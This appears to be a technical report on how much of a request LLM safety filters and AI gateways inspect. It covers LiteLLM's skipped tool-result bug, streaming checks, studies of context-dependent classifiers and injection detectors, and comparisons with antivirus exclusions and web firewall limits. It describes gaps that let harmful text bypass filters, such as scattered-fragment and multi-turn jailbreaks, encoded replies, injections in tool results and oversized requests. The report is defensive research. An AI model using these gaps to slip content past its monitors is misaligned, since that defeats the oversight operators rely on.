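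Agentgateway, an open-source project, has a `scope` setting that selects text by kind instead of by position. The administrator can choose any combination of the system prompt, messages, tool results and tool-call arguments. The default for requests is everything except the arguments. A list replaces the default instead of adding to it, so if an administrator tries to add the arguments by listing only those, the filter stops reading the other three. Marking a single block in Bedrock's Converse interface has a similar effect, but a mistake in the gateway can affect many applications at once.

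Leaving out the arguments makes some sense when the filter masks text. Arguments are usually structured data that a program has to parse, and agentgateway warns that masking part of them can make them invalid. Fiddler blocks the whole tool call instead, which prevents an email tool, for example, from trying to send a message to "[REDACTED EMAIL]".

Agentgateway's documented default now covers more of the conversation than it did when the project introduced the scope setting. According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, a filter in version 1.5 read tool content only if the administrator turned this on, and only the pattern-matching filter supported the setting. An earlier edition of agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* also limits the default to the system prompt and messages, while the current edition adds tool results.

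It is unclear which release made this change. The agentgateway *Release notes* for version 1.6 of the standalone edition list several changes to filters but not this one. An administrator who upgrades could therefore find that a filter has started reading tool results, although nobody changed its settings. That closes an important gap, but it may also raise bills and cause new false alarms.

Another change in version 1.6 could have the opposite effect. Some organisations add a prefix to the gateway's addresses, such as `/tenant-a/v1/messages`. Version 1.5 recognised requests to these addresses as conversations, but version 1.6 forwards them as "passthrough" traffic unless the administrator registers the prefix. The documentation for the Kubernetes edition says that filters don't run on passthrough traffic. If the standalone edition does the same, an upgrade could switch off the filter for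 every application that uses an unregistered prefix. The release notes tell administrators to register their prefixes, but the only consequence they mention of not doing so is that the gateway stops converting between request formats.

### Streamed replies

Many chat applications ask for a streamed reply so that the user can start reading before the model has finished. The caller makes this choice in each request, and that choice can determine whether the filter checks the reply. MuleSoft's gateway sends streamed replies to the client unchecked. Agentgateway does the same unless the administrator turns on streaming checks. A developer who requests streaming to get faster replies can therefore switch off the reply check without knowing it.

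To check a streamed reply before the user sees it, the gateway has to hold back some of the text. Kong lets the administrator choose how many tokens to collect before each check. With a smaller number, the guardrail can stop a bad reply sooner, but the gateway has to call the guardrail more often. With streaming checks on, agentgateway holds 1,024 bytes of text at a time, so a short reply arrives all at once and a long one arrives in bursts.

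Agentgateway can block a streamed reply but not edit it. If the administrator has set the filter to mask email addresses, addresses in a streamed reply go through unmasked, the client gets no error, and the gateway records no event. The agentgateway project recommends blocking instead of masking for streamed replies.

By default, LiteLLM checks a streamed reply too late to block it. Fiddler says the first words reach the client in about a second, while its check can take up to 12 seconds. If the check fails, LiteLLM sends an error after the client has received the whole reply. LiteLLM has another mode that holds text back until the filter has checked it, but when Fiddler tried that mode with its own filter, the reply was cut short and the stream ended in a connection error. Fiddler advises customers who need reliable enforcement to turn streaming off.

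Streaming the model's replies doesn't affect checks on the request, because the gateway has the complete request, including any tool results, before it calls the model.

### Tool results that LiteLLM skipped

LiteLLM accepts requests in several companies' formats, which store tool results in different places. In Anthropic's format, a message can contain a list of blocks. An ordinary text block stores its words under the key `text`, but a tool result stores them under `content`. The travel assistant might send the model these two blocks, a guest's review from the hotel search and a short request from the user:

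```json
"content": [
  {"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "search_1",
   "content": "Quiet rooms. Questions to ana@example.com."},
  {"type": "text", "text": "Please answer in English."}
]
```

The function that copied text out of these lists looked only for the `text` key, according to Anai-Guo (2026), in *fix(guardrails): scan Anthropic tool_result content blocks*. It would therefore skip the review and copy only the user's sentence from the second block. The filter would read and approve 25 of the 67 characters (37 per cent), but the model would receive both blocks.

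Nothing would alert the administrator. LiteLLM raised no error, and the response header that lists the applied filters would still include this one. A message that returns a tool result often contains nothing else, in which case the filter would recheck the older messages but check none of the new text.

Anai-Guo posted the report and a proposed fix on 3 June 2026. According to the report, the defect affected every filter connected through the generic interface, and the skipped text could include files, database rows and replies from other services. For example, a coding agent that opened a file containing a password would have sent the password to the model unchecked.

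It is less clear whether the defect was limited to Anthropic's format. OpenAI's format puts each tool result in a separate message with the role "tool". Fiddler says LiteLLM began extracting tool results from both formats in the same later release. But in June, LiteLLM already had a setting for skipping messages with the role "tool", which would have been pointless if LiteLLM never read those messages.

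The original fix added 18 lines that copied a tool result's text into the `texts` list. Greptile, an automated code reviewer, found that the fix worked for reading but not for writing. The gateway still wrote every edited passage to the `text` key. If the filter masked the email address in the review, the block would become:

```json
{"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "search_1",
 "content": "Quiet rooms. Questions to ana@example.com.",
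 "text": "Quiet rooms. Questions to [REDACTED EMAIL]."}
```

The masked version would go into a new field and the original would stay where it was, so the request would still contain the unmasked address even though the filter reported masking it. This affected only masking, because blocking a request didn't require writing anything back.

Anai-Guo corrected the write-back about three hours after the first version, according to CodSpeed (2026), a service that tests code changes. The gateway had been recording which message and block each passage came from. Because a tool result can contain its own list of text blocks, the corrected version also recorded the passage's position in that list.

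A second automated reviewer, Veria AI, found that the setting for skipping tool messages looked for the role "tool", but Anthropic's format puts tool results inside a message with the role "user". An administrator could tell LiteLLM to skip tool results, and the fix would send them to the filter anyway. This is usually safer than inspecting too little, but an administrator may have chosen the setting to keep customer records away from an outside filter company.

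Greptile also pointed out that the fix had no automated tests. A test could send a message like the one above, check that both passages appear in the list, then mask one and check that the original is gone. This test would have caught both the original defect and the write-back error.

LiteLLM solved the problem in version 1.97.0 by scanning tool traffic in Anthropic's format, a change it credits to a proposal other than Anai-Guo's. Anai-Guo's proposal still had the skip-setting problem when Veria AI reviewed it. The skip setting now works with Anthropic's format too, according to LiteLLM's current documentation. Fiddler has confirmed that its filter reads tool results on version 1.98.0. For filters like Fiddler's, administrators on versions before 1.97.0 still have the gap and can't close it by changing the filter's own settings.

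Neither Anai-Guo nor LiteLLM describes an attack or data leak through the defect. The number of organisations that used an affected combination of filter and request format is unknown.

LiteLLM version 1.97.0 added a setting that makes a filter read only tool results. It is designed for companies that want to check outsiders' text for injections without their own instructions triggering false alarms. The setting is the reverse of marking only the user's question for inspection, and it fits the evidence that models resist direct injections better than indirect ones. It would be a poor choice for a filter that looks for abuse from users, but an administrator can run two filters with different scopes.

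The defect arose because the code copied only the fields it recognised. A gateway could instead copy every string in the request, whatever its key, much as WSO2's default does. The filter would then read many useless field names and identifiers and might raise more false alarms, but it would not miss text in a new kind of block. The gateway could also compare the number of characters it copied with the number it forwarded. In the hotel example, a coverage figure of 37 per cent would have given the administrator a reason to investigate.

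### Similar gaps in LiteLLM and agentgateway

LiteLLM later fixed two more gaps in its handling of Anthropic's format. One involved the arguments of past tool calls, which a coding agent such as Claude Code resends with the rest of the conversation in each request. Fiddler reports that LiteLLM did not pass these arguments to filters before version 1.103.0. If an agent had put a password into a command, later requests would have repeated it unchecked. Fiddler tested version 1.106.0 and found that its filter now blocks such requests. As of 28 October 2026, LiteLLM had not closed a report that the fix does not work for filters that read only the `texts` list.

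Anthropic's format also keeps the main system prompt outside the list of messages, and LiteLLM's filters began reading it only in version 1.103.0. Anthropic's Claude Desktop and Cowork applications send a long system prompt with every request. LiteLLM warns that a strict prompt-attack filter can now block this prompt even when the user's words are harmless. An administrator can prevent this by excluding the system prompt again.

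Some differences between formats are deliberate. The Palo Alto Networks filter reads only the latest user message by default in Anthropic-format requests, but according to LiteLLM, this limit doesn't apply to other formats. A developer who switches an application's format may therefore change how much the filter reads, even though the administrator's settings stay the same.

A large request can also go partly uninspected. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes a defect that affected the rules administrators write to allow or deny requests. Before version 1.4.0, if a request exceeded agentgateway's inspection limit, a rule received only the beginning of it, with no sign that anything was missing. The gateway then forwarded the whole request. Guan found the defect during a security review and reports no attack that used it.

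Since version 1.4.0, a rule that requires the full text of an oversized request fails instead of receiving part of it. This makes the missing text detectable, but the request may still go through, because a deny rule that fails doesn't block anything. Agentgateway therefore recommends rules that state the conditions a request must meet, since the gateway rejects the request if it can't evaluate them.

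## Experiments on how much of a conversation a filter should see

The gaps in LiteLLM and agentgateway were plainly defects, because filters never received text that administrators expected them to check. Whether a filter should receive as much text as possible is less clear, because many filters are themselves language models, and their verdict on a sentence can change with the text around it. Extra text helped a filter recognise harm in some recent experiments, but in others it made the filter miss harm it had previously caught.

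### Judging a reply together with the conversation

Suppose a customer asks the cleaning company's assistant, "Can both go in the same bucket?" and the model answers, "Yes, that's fine." A filter that reads only the answer has no basis for flagging it, because the danger comes from the question and the earlier turns about bleach and limescale remover.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The 2025 version used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past both. In one, the attacker scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text and had the model assemble them. In the other, the model answered in substitute words that only someone who had read the prompt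 could understand.

Anthropic replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*. It reads the prompt, then the reply in batches as the model writes it, and judges each batch together with the preceding conversation. Testers attacked several versions, trying to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious breach if it extracted answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

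| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first exchange classifier had about half the breach rate of the older design and refused about half as much ordinary traffic. The lower breach rate could easily be luck, because the classifier had two breaches in 226,000 attempts, and the older design's rate would have produced only about four. But the three exchange-based systems together had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, so luck is a less likely explanation.

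It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the added context. The exchange classifier also used a larger model than the older design used to check replies, which is why it used 50 per cent more compute. The larger model might have caught some of the attacks without access to the prompt.

The production system needs little extra computation because a *linear probe* checks every exchange and passes only about 5.5 per cent of them to a larger classifier. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already computes as it reads and writes. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1 per cent to the computation required, compared with 23 per cent for the 2025 system. The 2025 system also refused 0.38 per cent of traffic, but a later build of the same design refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the drop in refusals came from something other than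 reading the exchange.

A probe also avoids the problem of marks because it works from the model's own processing of the conversation, so a caller should not be able to keep text from it while still sending that text to the model. The probe can still misclassify text. Running one also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a gateway in front of another company's model does not have.

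Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found no method that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts working outside the bounty programme had found such methods for the two-classifier version. All these tests concerned weapons, so they don't show how well an exchange classifier would catch a planted sales pitch or enforce a ban on mixing cleaning products.

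### Harmless documents that change the verdict

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents affect a filter's judgment. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application searches for documents and adds them to the prompt, as the cleaning company does with its help pages. The filters were three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two OpenAI gpt-oss models prompted to do the same job.

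One experiment used 6,795 harmful questions from seven public test sets. Each filter judged every question alone, then judged it again with five Wikipedia passages that a search had found for it. The passages were harmless and the question was the same, so the verdict should not have changed.

The filters' verdicts changed in 10.9 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 3 per cent for the steadiest filter to 24 per cent for Llama Guard 4. In about 72 per cent of these changes, the filter passed a harmful question it had previously flagged.

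In the test on replies, eight models wrote 54,179 answers. Each filter judged each answer twice, first with the question and then with both the question and the passages. The verdict changed in 8.4 per cent of cases. She and her colleagues checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64 per cent were for the worse.

The pattern was different for 1,569 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The filters changed their verdicts on about 14 per cent of these questions, but only a third of the changes were for the worse. Encyclopaedia text apparently pushed the filters towards "safe" whatever the question was, which reduces both false alarms and detections, much as a more lenient threshold would. A developer might therefore recover some detections by using requests that contain documents to choose the threshold.

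A single passage caused most of the trouble, and increasing the number to ten usually added little. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, as did passages from a different search method. Two attempted remedies had limited success:

- Having the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer reduced the changes by about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers. The smaller model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20 per cent of cases.
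- Telling the filters to ignore retrieved documents reduced the changes for three of the five filters on questions and for all five on answers. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes on questions were for the worse.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's. The exchange classifier received text it needed to understand the reply, whereas the Wikipedia passages had no bearing on whether the question was harmful. Special training doesn't explain the difference, because Anthropic's first exchange classifier was just its prompt classifier applied to whole exchanges.

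The results also don't justify leaving documents unchecked. The experiment used only harmless passages, so it did not measure how much reading a document helps a filter catch an attack inside it. For the cleaning company, the experiment is a reason to check the customer's question separately from the help pages, even if the filter reads both.

### A short harmful passage in a long text

Agents and long conversations produce much longer inputs than five passages. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid a labelled passage in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 filter configurations, the share of harmful passages caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. Llama Guard 3's detection rate fell from 66 to 15 per cent, while that of the most resistant filter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, fell from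 84 to 69 per cent.

The filters failed mainly because the harmful passage was such a small share of the input, not because the input was long. When Chen and colleagues filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage, the average catch rate fell from 85 to 68 per cent, compared with a fall from 76 to 25 per cent when the rest of the text was harmless. The filters found a passage more easily near the start or end of the text than in the middle. The catch rate still fell with length when the surrounding text was real chat, computer code or Chinese.

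One further test bears directly on how callers choose a scope. Chen and colleagues took six filters and inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 words, and controlled which words the filter could use:

| What the filter could use | Harmful inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| The whole input | 47.8% |
| Only the harmful passage | 70.2% |
| The same amount of harmless text, without the harmful passage | 24.0% |

Narrowing the scope improved detection when the inspected text still included the harmful part, and made it much worse when it didn't. Callers have to choose what to inspect before they know where the harm is, and they usually choose by the source of each passage. A caller who marks only the user's question is assuming that any harm will be there.

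Chen and colleagues tried splitting the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, checking each separately and flagging the input if any chunk failed. In their full method, the filter first reads the whole input and checks chunks only if it finds nothing. This raised the average catch rate from 74 to 100 per cent on one collection of long attacks and from 65 to 81 per cent on another. But on the main test set, the share of harmless inputs flagged rose from 17 to 29 per cent, and the filter processed up to three times as much text.

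### Filters that cannot read a long request

Some filters accept only short inputs, so longer ones must be split. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two small classifiers that detect injections and jailbreaks and can read 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 2,000 characters of English. Meta recommends dividing longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

The cleaning company's 14,700-character request is about 3,700 tokens, so it would need eight segments. If the developer instead passed in the whole request and the software cut it off at the limit, the classifier would check only 14 per cent of it. With the system prompt first, that would cover the developer's instructions and a few hundred characters of the help pages, but not the customer's question. This could happen even if the developer had marked every passage for checking.

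Cutting off the end of a long input is common practice. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen injection detectors as their documentation describes, with limits of 512 to 2,048 tokens. Only Meta's Prompt Guard models and a detector called Sheltron came with instructions for checking a long input in several pieces. For the other detectors, Liu's setup cut off long inputs.

Sheltron uses overlapping windows to reduce the risk of cutting an instruction in half. It reads 1,024 tokens, moves forward 768 and reads again, so an instruction of up to 256 tokens always appears whole in at least one window. The cleaning company's request would take five passes instead of the four without overlap. An attack spread across distant parts of the request could still go undetected.

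### How false alarms add up

Each extra segment gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose the filter wrongly flags a harmless segment with probability *f*. It passes that segment with probability 1 − *f*, and passes *k* independent segments with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore:

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

For a request with 15 segments, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per segment gives a 14 per cent chance that the filter wrongly flags the request. A rate of 0.1 per cent lowers that chance to 1.5 per cent. To keep it at 1 per cent, the filter could wrongly flag only about one segment in 1,500.

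The formula assumes that false alarms on different segments are independent. Real segments often share an author, a topic or a layout. If a filter mistakes one hotel record for an attack, it may well make the same mistake with the next ten. The false alarms then cluster in a few requests instead of spreading over many. With 15 segments and a 1 per cent rate for each, the true chance of at least one false alarm in a request could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if the alarms always coincide, to 15 per cent, if they never do.

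Liu's experiment provides a check on the arithmetic. Liu ran the correct tool calls for 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a public test for agents, without any attack. This produced 339 harmless tool results, or about 3.5 per task. The table compares the share of tasks in which a detector flagged at least one result with the share the formula predicts from that average.

| Detector | Results wrongly flagged | Tasks with a false alarm | Formula's prediction |
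|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 12% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 71% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 74% |

The formula works well for the two ProtectAI detectors but overestimates how many tasks the other two affect. Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more results than ProtectAI v2 but affected far fewer tasks, so its alarms must have been more concentrated. The prediction is only approximate because some tasks produce many more results than others.

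The gap between the predicted and observed rates is wider in Chen and colleagues' data. With 256-word chunks, the filters wrongly flagged 14 per cent of harmless inputs that fitted in one chunk, 21 per cent of those with four chunks, 28 per cent with 16 and 45 per cent with 128. Starting from the 14 per cent rate for one chunk, the formula predicts 46 per cent for four chunks and 91 per cent for 16.

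One reason is that some chunks were more difficult than others. Each input contained a harmless test passage, sometimes from a collection designed to provoke false alarms. The rest was Wikipedia text from which Chen and colleagues had removed anything that a group of filters flagged. A company's own documents haven't been screened this way, so they might cause more alarms than the text in these experiments did.

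A good detector can keep the problem small in short tasks. One called Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo results. On a second benchmark, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, it flagged 0.7 per cent. If those alarms were independent, they would still interrupt about one in ten tasks with 15 tool results.

### How the label and format affect a filter

The false-alarm rate also depends on how the application presents the text. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each passage. When Liu labelled customer-service records as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false-alarm rate fell from 85.6 to 4.4 per cent, which suggests that a wrong label can greatly increase false alarms. Microsoft's Prompt Shields similarly separates documents from the user's text.

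Field names can also cause false alarms. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a harmless tool result that reported only that a password had been updated. When Liu removed the field names from a set of tool results, PIGuard's false alarms fell from 20.0 to 6.7 per cent, while its detection rate barely changed. A gateway that sends the filter the whole request body, as WSO2's does by default, also sends the field names.

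More context can also cause more false alarms in a filter that was not designed to use it. Liu gave Sheltron the user's original request along with each tool result, which might have helped it recognise instructions that didn't fit the request. Its false-alarm rate on the customer-service records rose from 4.4 to 69.7 per cent. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, so the result is not evidence against designing a filter to read both the request and the tool result.

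A vendor's published score may be little help in choosing a filter for tool results. With thresholds set to allow 1 per cent false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1 per cent of the attacks in a collection of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1 per cent of those in AgentDojo's tool results. PIGuard's training data included examples from the first collection. Horizon-Labs, trained on text that resembles tool results, caught 82.2 per cent in AgentDojo. These were fixed attacks, so an attacker who studied either detector would probably get more past it. A team can estimate a filter's false-alarm rate without any attacks by running it on ordinary tool results from its own agent.

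### Checking every span or judging all spans together

A filter that reads every character of a request can check each span separately, which keeps a short harmful passage from getting lost in a long text. Or it can check all the spans together, which lets it detect harm that no single span contains, as with the bucket question.

*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) tested cases in which the surrounding facts determine whether an action is safe. For example, waiting before stopping a computer process is usually the cautious choice, but not if the process is encrypting a company's files. In 24 such scenarios, three filters that read only the agent's proposed action caught none of the harmful choices. A judge that also received the current facts caught all 24 and raised no false alarms. The scenarios were few and purpose-built, and Choi and Kwon intended the judge to show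 the best possible result. Still, changing the three filters' thresholds could not have helped, because the text they read did not contain the evidence.

Tests on long conversations are less favourable to reading turns together. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that measures how strongly a prompt pulls on the parts of a model associated with unsafe requests. The detector was applied to single user turns, groups of turns and all the user's turns at once, using 537 human-written multi-turn attacks and 2,000 harmless conversations from real users.

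The best amount of context depended on the model, even though the detection method was the same. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the detector worked best when it read single turns. It scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation 81 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when it read all the turns together. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, the detector worked best when it read all the turns together, but at 59 per cent it was not much better than guessing.

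Neither approach worked against Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually leads the model towards harmful answers. On Llama, the detector did no better than chance when it read single turns, and worse when it read several together. It read only the user's messages, while much of the harmful content in these attacks appeared in the model's replies. The choice of which side to read probably mattered more here than the number of turns.

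Sheta and colleagues also found that a threshold chosen using invented harmless conversations failed on real ones. For groups of three turns, the filter flagged 9 per cent of the invented conversations and 91 per cent of the real ones. A developer who widens a filter's scope should therefore reset its threshold using real traffic of the same length and kind.

Joint reading can also cause false alarms. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that when an agent's history contains an injection, many filters flag its later tool calls even if they are harmless. If the travel assistant has read a malicious review and ignored it, the filter might still block an ordinary hotel booking. Some companies would accept that as a precaution, but a blocked booking does not show that the agent obeyed the review.

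Compressing the conversation is a possible compromise. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, trained filters on conversations condensed into a single message. The best version caught 93.8 per cent of attacks while reading an average of 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231. The detection rate does not measure how often the filter flagged harmless conversations. Compression could also remove the detail that makes a request dangerous.

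An application can check each segment separately and, if one triggers an alarm, send the whole request to a second filter instead of blocking it. If 15 segments each have a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, 14 per cent of harmless requests would go to the second filter. A second check can keep refusals low. Anthropic's production system refuses fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that its probe sends for a second check.

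However, if the first filter reads spans separately and flags none of them, the second filter never receives the request. The bucket question would get through this way because each part would look harmless on its own. Anthropic's design avoids this because its first stage, which uses little compute, monitors the whole exchange. An application without access to the model's internals would need a different first check that reads the spans together, or would have to send some requests to the second filter even when no span is flagged.

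## Partial scanning in antivirus software and web firewalls

Antivirus programs and web firewalls also skip some material, for much the same reasons that callers narrow a safety filter's scope. Scanning everything takes time, and a scanner can do damage by interfering with something harmless. Microsoft long advised customers to exclude parts of its email server from antivirus scans, then withdrew some of that advice in 2023. Web firewalls commonly inspect only the beginning of a large request.

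### The antivirus exclusions for Exchange

Exchange Server, Microsoft's email software for organisations that run their own mail servers, keeps mail in database and log files that it changes constantly. If an antivirus program locks or quarantines one of these files, the server can fail and lose data, according to Microsoft's *Running Windows antivirus software on Exchange servers*. Microsoft therefore tells administrators to set *exclusions*, which make the antivirus skip certain folders, running programs and file types.

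In February 2023, Microsoft's *Update on the Exchange Server Antivirus Exclusions* (2023) advised customers to remove four of them:

| Exclusion | What it is |
|---|---|
| Temporary ASP.NET Files folder | Compiled code for web pages |
| Inetsrv folder | Program files of IIS, the Windows web server |
| PowerShell process | The program that runs administrators' commands and scripts |
| w3wp process | The part of IIS that runs web applications |

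None of the four is a mail database. The announcement doesn't explain why each was on the list, but Microsoft's general guidance warns that scanning the wrong processes can also harm Exchange.

Microsoft withdrew the four exclusions because they could hide web shells and backdoor modules. A web shell is a script that an attacker leaves on a web server to control it through ordinary web requests. A backdoor module serves a similar purpose but runs as an extension of IIS. In 2022, Microsoft described a campaign against Exchange servers in which attackers left web shells and later installed a module that could list mailboxes and export their contents. Such modules are hard to detect even when antivirus software scans them, because they sit among legitimate modules and have the same structure.

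The announcement reports no attack that succeeded because of an exclusion. In the 2022 campaign, the attackers put their module outside the two folders that Microsoft later removed from its list. The w3wp exclusion might still have covered the module, since some antivirus programs skip every file that an excluded process opens.

Microsoft said it had confirmed that removing the four exclusions did not affect performance or stability on an up-to-date Exchange Server 2019 running Microsoft's own antivirus, Defender, but it published no measurements. For the 2013 and 2016 versions, it said only that it believed the change was safe, and told customers to restore the exclusions if problems arose. So on current servers, the exclusions apparently left files unscanned for no benefit. Microsoft doesn't say how long that had been true.

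Withdrawing the advice did not change the settings on any server. Defender sets some exclusions automatically, and Microsoft updates the built-in list for Windows files, but its *Exclusions overview* explains that customers usually have to add exclusions for Exchange themselves. An administrator who had followed the old advice and missed the announcement would still have had all four exclusions in place.

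Most of Microsoft's exclusion list for Exchange remains, including more than 20 folders and 40 processes. The reason for excluding the databases still applies. The US, Australian and Canadian government agencies NSA, CISA, ASD's ACSC and Cyber Centre (2025) describe Exchange servers as under continuous attack but still refer administrators to the list.

Other scans still cover some of the excluded material. Mail passes through the excluded folders, but Microsoft expects customers to scan it with separate email security software. Defender's automatic exclusions for Windows Server apply only to real-time protection, so scheduled and manual scans still read the excluded files. The cleaning company's nightly check of its help pages would work the same way.

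Microsoft later widened another antivirus scan on Exchange. Exchange can pass each incoming web request to the antivirus before acting on it, but at first it passed only the headers, which describe the request. Microsoft's *Stopping attacks against on-premises Exchange Server and SharePoint Server with AMSI* explains that this was "no longer enough" because many attacks had moved into the body, which contains the submitted data. An update in November 2024 let Exchange pass the body too.

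As of 2025, body scanning was off by default in Exchange because it could slow the server. According to Microsoft, when an administrator turns it on, it scans the first 4,096 bytes, a limit the administrator can raise to 1 MB. Exchange logs only the requests that the antivirus flags, so it keeps no record of whether an unflagged request was read in full or only in part.

### AWS WAF's limits on large requests

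A web application firewall checks requests before a website receives them. It looks for attacks such as SQL injection, in which a visitor submits text that the site's database then runs as a command. Amazon's firewall, AWS WAF, can inspect only part of a large body. The limit depends on the service behind the firewall, as AWS explains:

- For Application Load Balancer and AppSync, the firewall reads the first 8 KB, and customers can't change this.
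- For CloudFront, API Gateway, AgentCore's gateway and several others, it reads the first 16 KB by default. Customers can raise this to 64 KB, usually at extra cost.

Headers and cookies have separate limits. The website always receives the whole request, even when the firewall inspects only part of it. For a 20,000-byte form, a firewall in front of a load balancer inspects 41 per cent of the text, and one in front of API Gateway inspects 82 per cent at the default setting. Like classifiers that accept only 512 tokens, the firewall stops at a fixed position regardless of who wrote the text.

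For each rule, the administrator decides what happens when a request is over the limit. The consequences depend on whether the rule blocks suspected attacks or allows acceptable requests through a firewall that blocks everything else.

| Choice for oversized requests | In a rule that blocks attacks | In a rule that allows acceptable requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue**: check the part within the limit | Misses an attack in the unread part | May admit an attack in the unread part |
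| **Match**: treat the request as matching, without checking it | Blocks every oversized request, including legitimate ones | Admits every oversized request, including attacks |
| **No match**: treat the request as not matching, without checking it | Misses attacks even in the part it could have read | Leaves legitimate oversized requests blocked, unless another rule admits them |

"Match" is therefore the strict choice in a rule that blocks requests and the lenient one in a rule that allows them. The more lenient "No match" still makes sense in a blocking rule if another rule already stops oversized requests.

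In the AWS console, the administrator must pick one of the three options. If someone creates the rule through code and omits the setting, it defaults to "Continue". Nobody is likely to notice the resulting gap in inspection, as with a safety filter that reads too little, whereas wrongly choosing "Match" soon brings complaints about failed uploads.

AWS recommends blocking oversized requests except to pages that need them. Suppose the travel agency's website lets customers upload photographs of their passports. The agency could add a rule, ahead of the others, that allows large requests to the upload page. But AWS WAF stops inspecting a request as soon as a rule allows it, so the later rules won't check even the first 16 KB of those uploads.

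AWS's instructions for handling large requests avoid this. The administrator makes the size rule label oversized requests instead of blocking them, then adds a rule that blocks labelled requests unless they are going to the upload page. Uploads then go on to the remaining rules, which check as much of each one as the limit allows.

The ready-made size rule in those instructions blocks any body above 8 KB. On services where the firewall can read 16 KB, the rule would block a legitimate 12,000-byte form even though the firewall could have checked all of it. An administrator can avoid these false alarms by writing a size rule that matches the firewall's limit.

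An administrator can use the firewall's log to count oversized requests before deciding whether to block them. According to AWS's *Log fields for protection pack (web ACL) traffic*, the log lists the parts of a request that exceeded the limit, but omits any part that no rule checks. AWS WAF also doesn't log the body's contents, so an investigator would need the website's own records to see the unread portion of an oversized body.

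The protocol can also cause gaps. AWS warns that rules that inspect a request's body don't apply to gRPC, a format that programs use to communicate. The effect resembles LiteLLM's failure to pass on tool results in Anthropic's format, except that AWS documents the omission. With another protocol, HTTP/2, a load balancer by default has the firewall inspect whatever data has arrived so far. AWS recommends waiting for more data in most cases, but that can break applications in which both sides send data at the same time.

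### What happened when firewalls read more

In March 2024, AWS doubled the default inspection limit from 8 to 16 KB for API Gateway and three other services, and let customers pay to raise it to as much as 64 KB (AWS, 2024). It left the limit for load balancers at 8 KB. AWS gave no reason for these figures in the announcement, and no data on missed attacks or false alarms.

In December 2025, Cloudflare, which runs a firewall for many websites, increased how much of each request the firewall reads. It did so because researchers had disclosed a flaw in React, a widely used library for building websites, that could let an attacker run code on the server. Requests to React applications can commonly be as large as 1 MB, but the firewall read at most 128 KB, and less on cheaper plans. Cloudflare's *Increased WAF payload limit for all plans* (2025) announced that the firewall would now read up to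 1 MB on every plan.

False alarms rose sharply, and Cloudflare reversed the change for paying customers. Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) lists the restored limits as 8 KB for the Professional and Business plans and 128 KB for Enterprise. Free plans kept the 1 MB limit because their false alarms had not increased. Cloudflare can therefore inspect far more of a request to a website on a free plan than of one to a paying customer's website, unless the customer requests the higher limit.

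The surge was worst in two of Cloudflare's standard rule sets. Cloudflare published no rates, so the extra false alarms can't be compared with the extra attacks caught. The result fits the experiments in which safety filters flagged more harmless requests as they checked more segments.

The wider scope also led indirectly to an outage. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger requests, so Cloudflare's engineers switched it off, which triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed in the company's software for years. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected websites accounting for 28 per cent of the traffic it handles.

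### Where the comparison with safety filters holds

Microsoft recommended which parts of Exchange a scanner should skip, and each server's administrator followed this advice. A Bedrock caller who leaves a system prompt unmarked relies on a similar claim to know the application best. Microsoft's claim was strong because it wrote Exchange, but its list still went out of date as attackers changed their methods.

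Firewall limits are more like the Converse fields that callers cannot mark. The provider sets a maximum, and the administrator can only choose a limit within it. Neither case involves an application choosing a new scope for each request, so neither is evidence of how often callers mark text badly.

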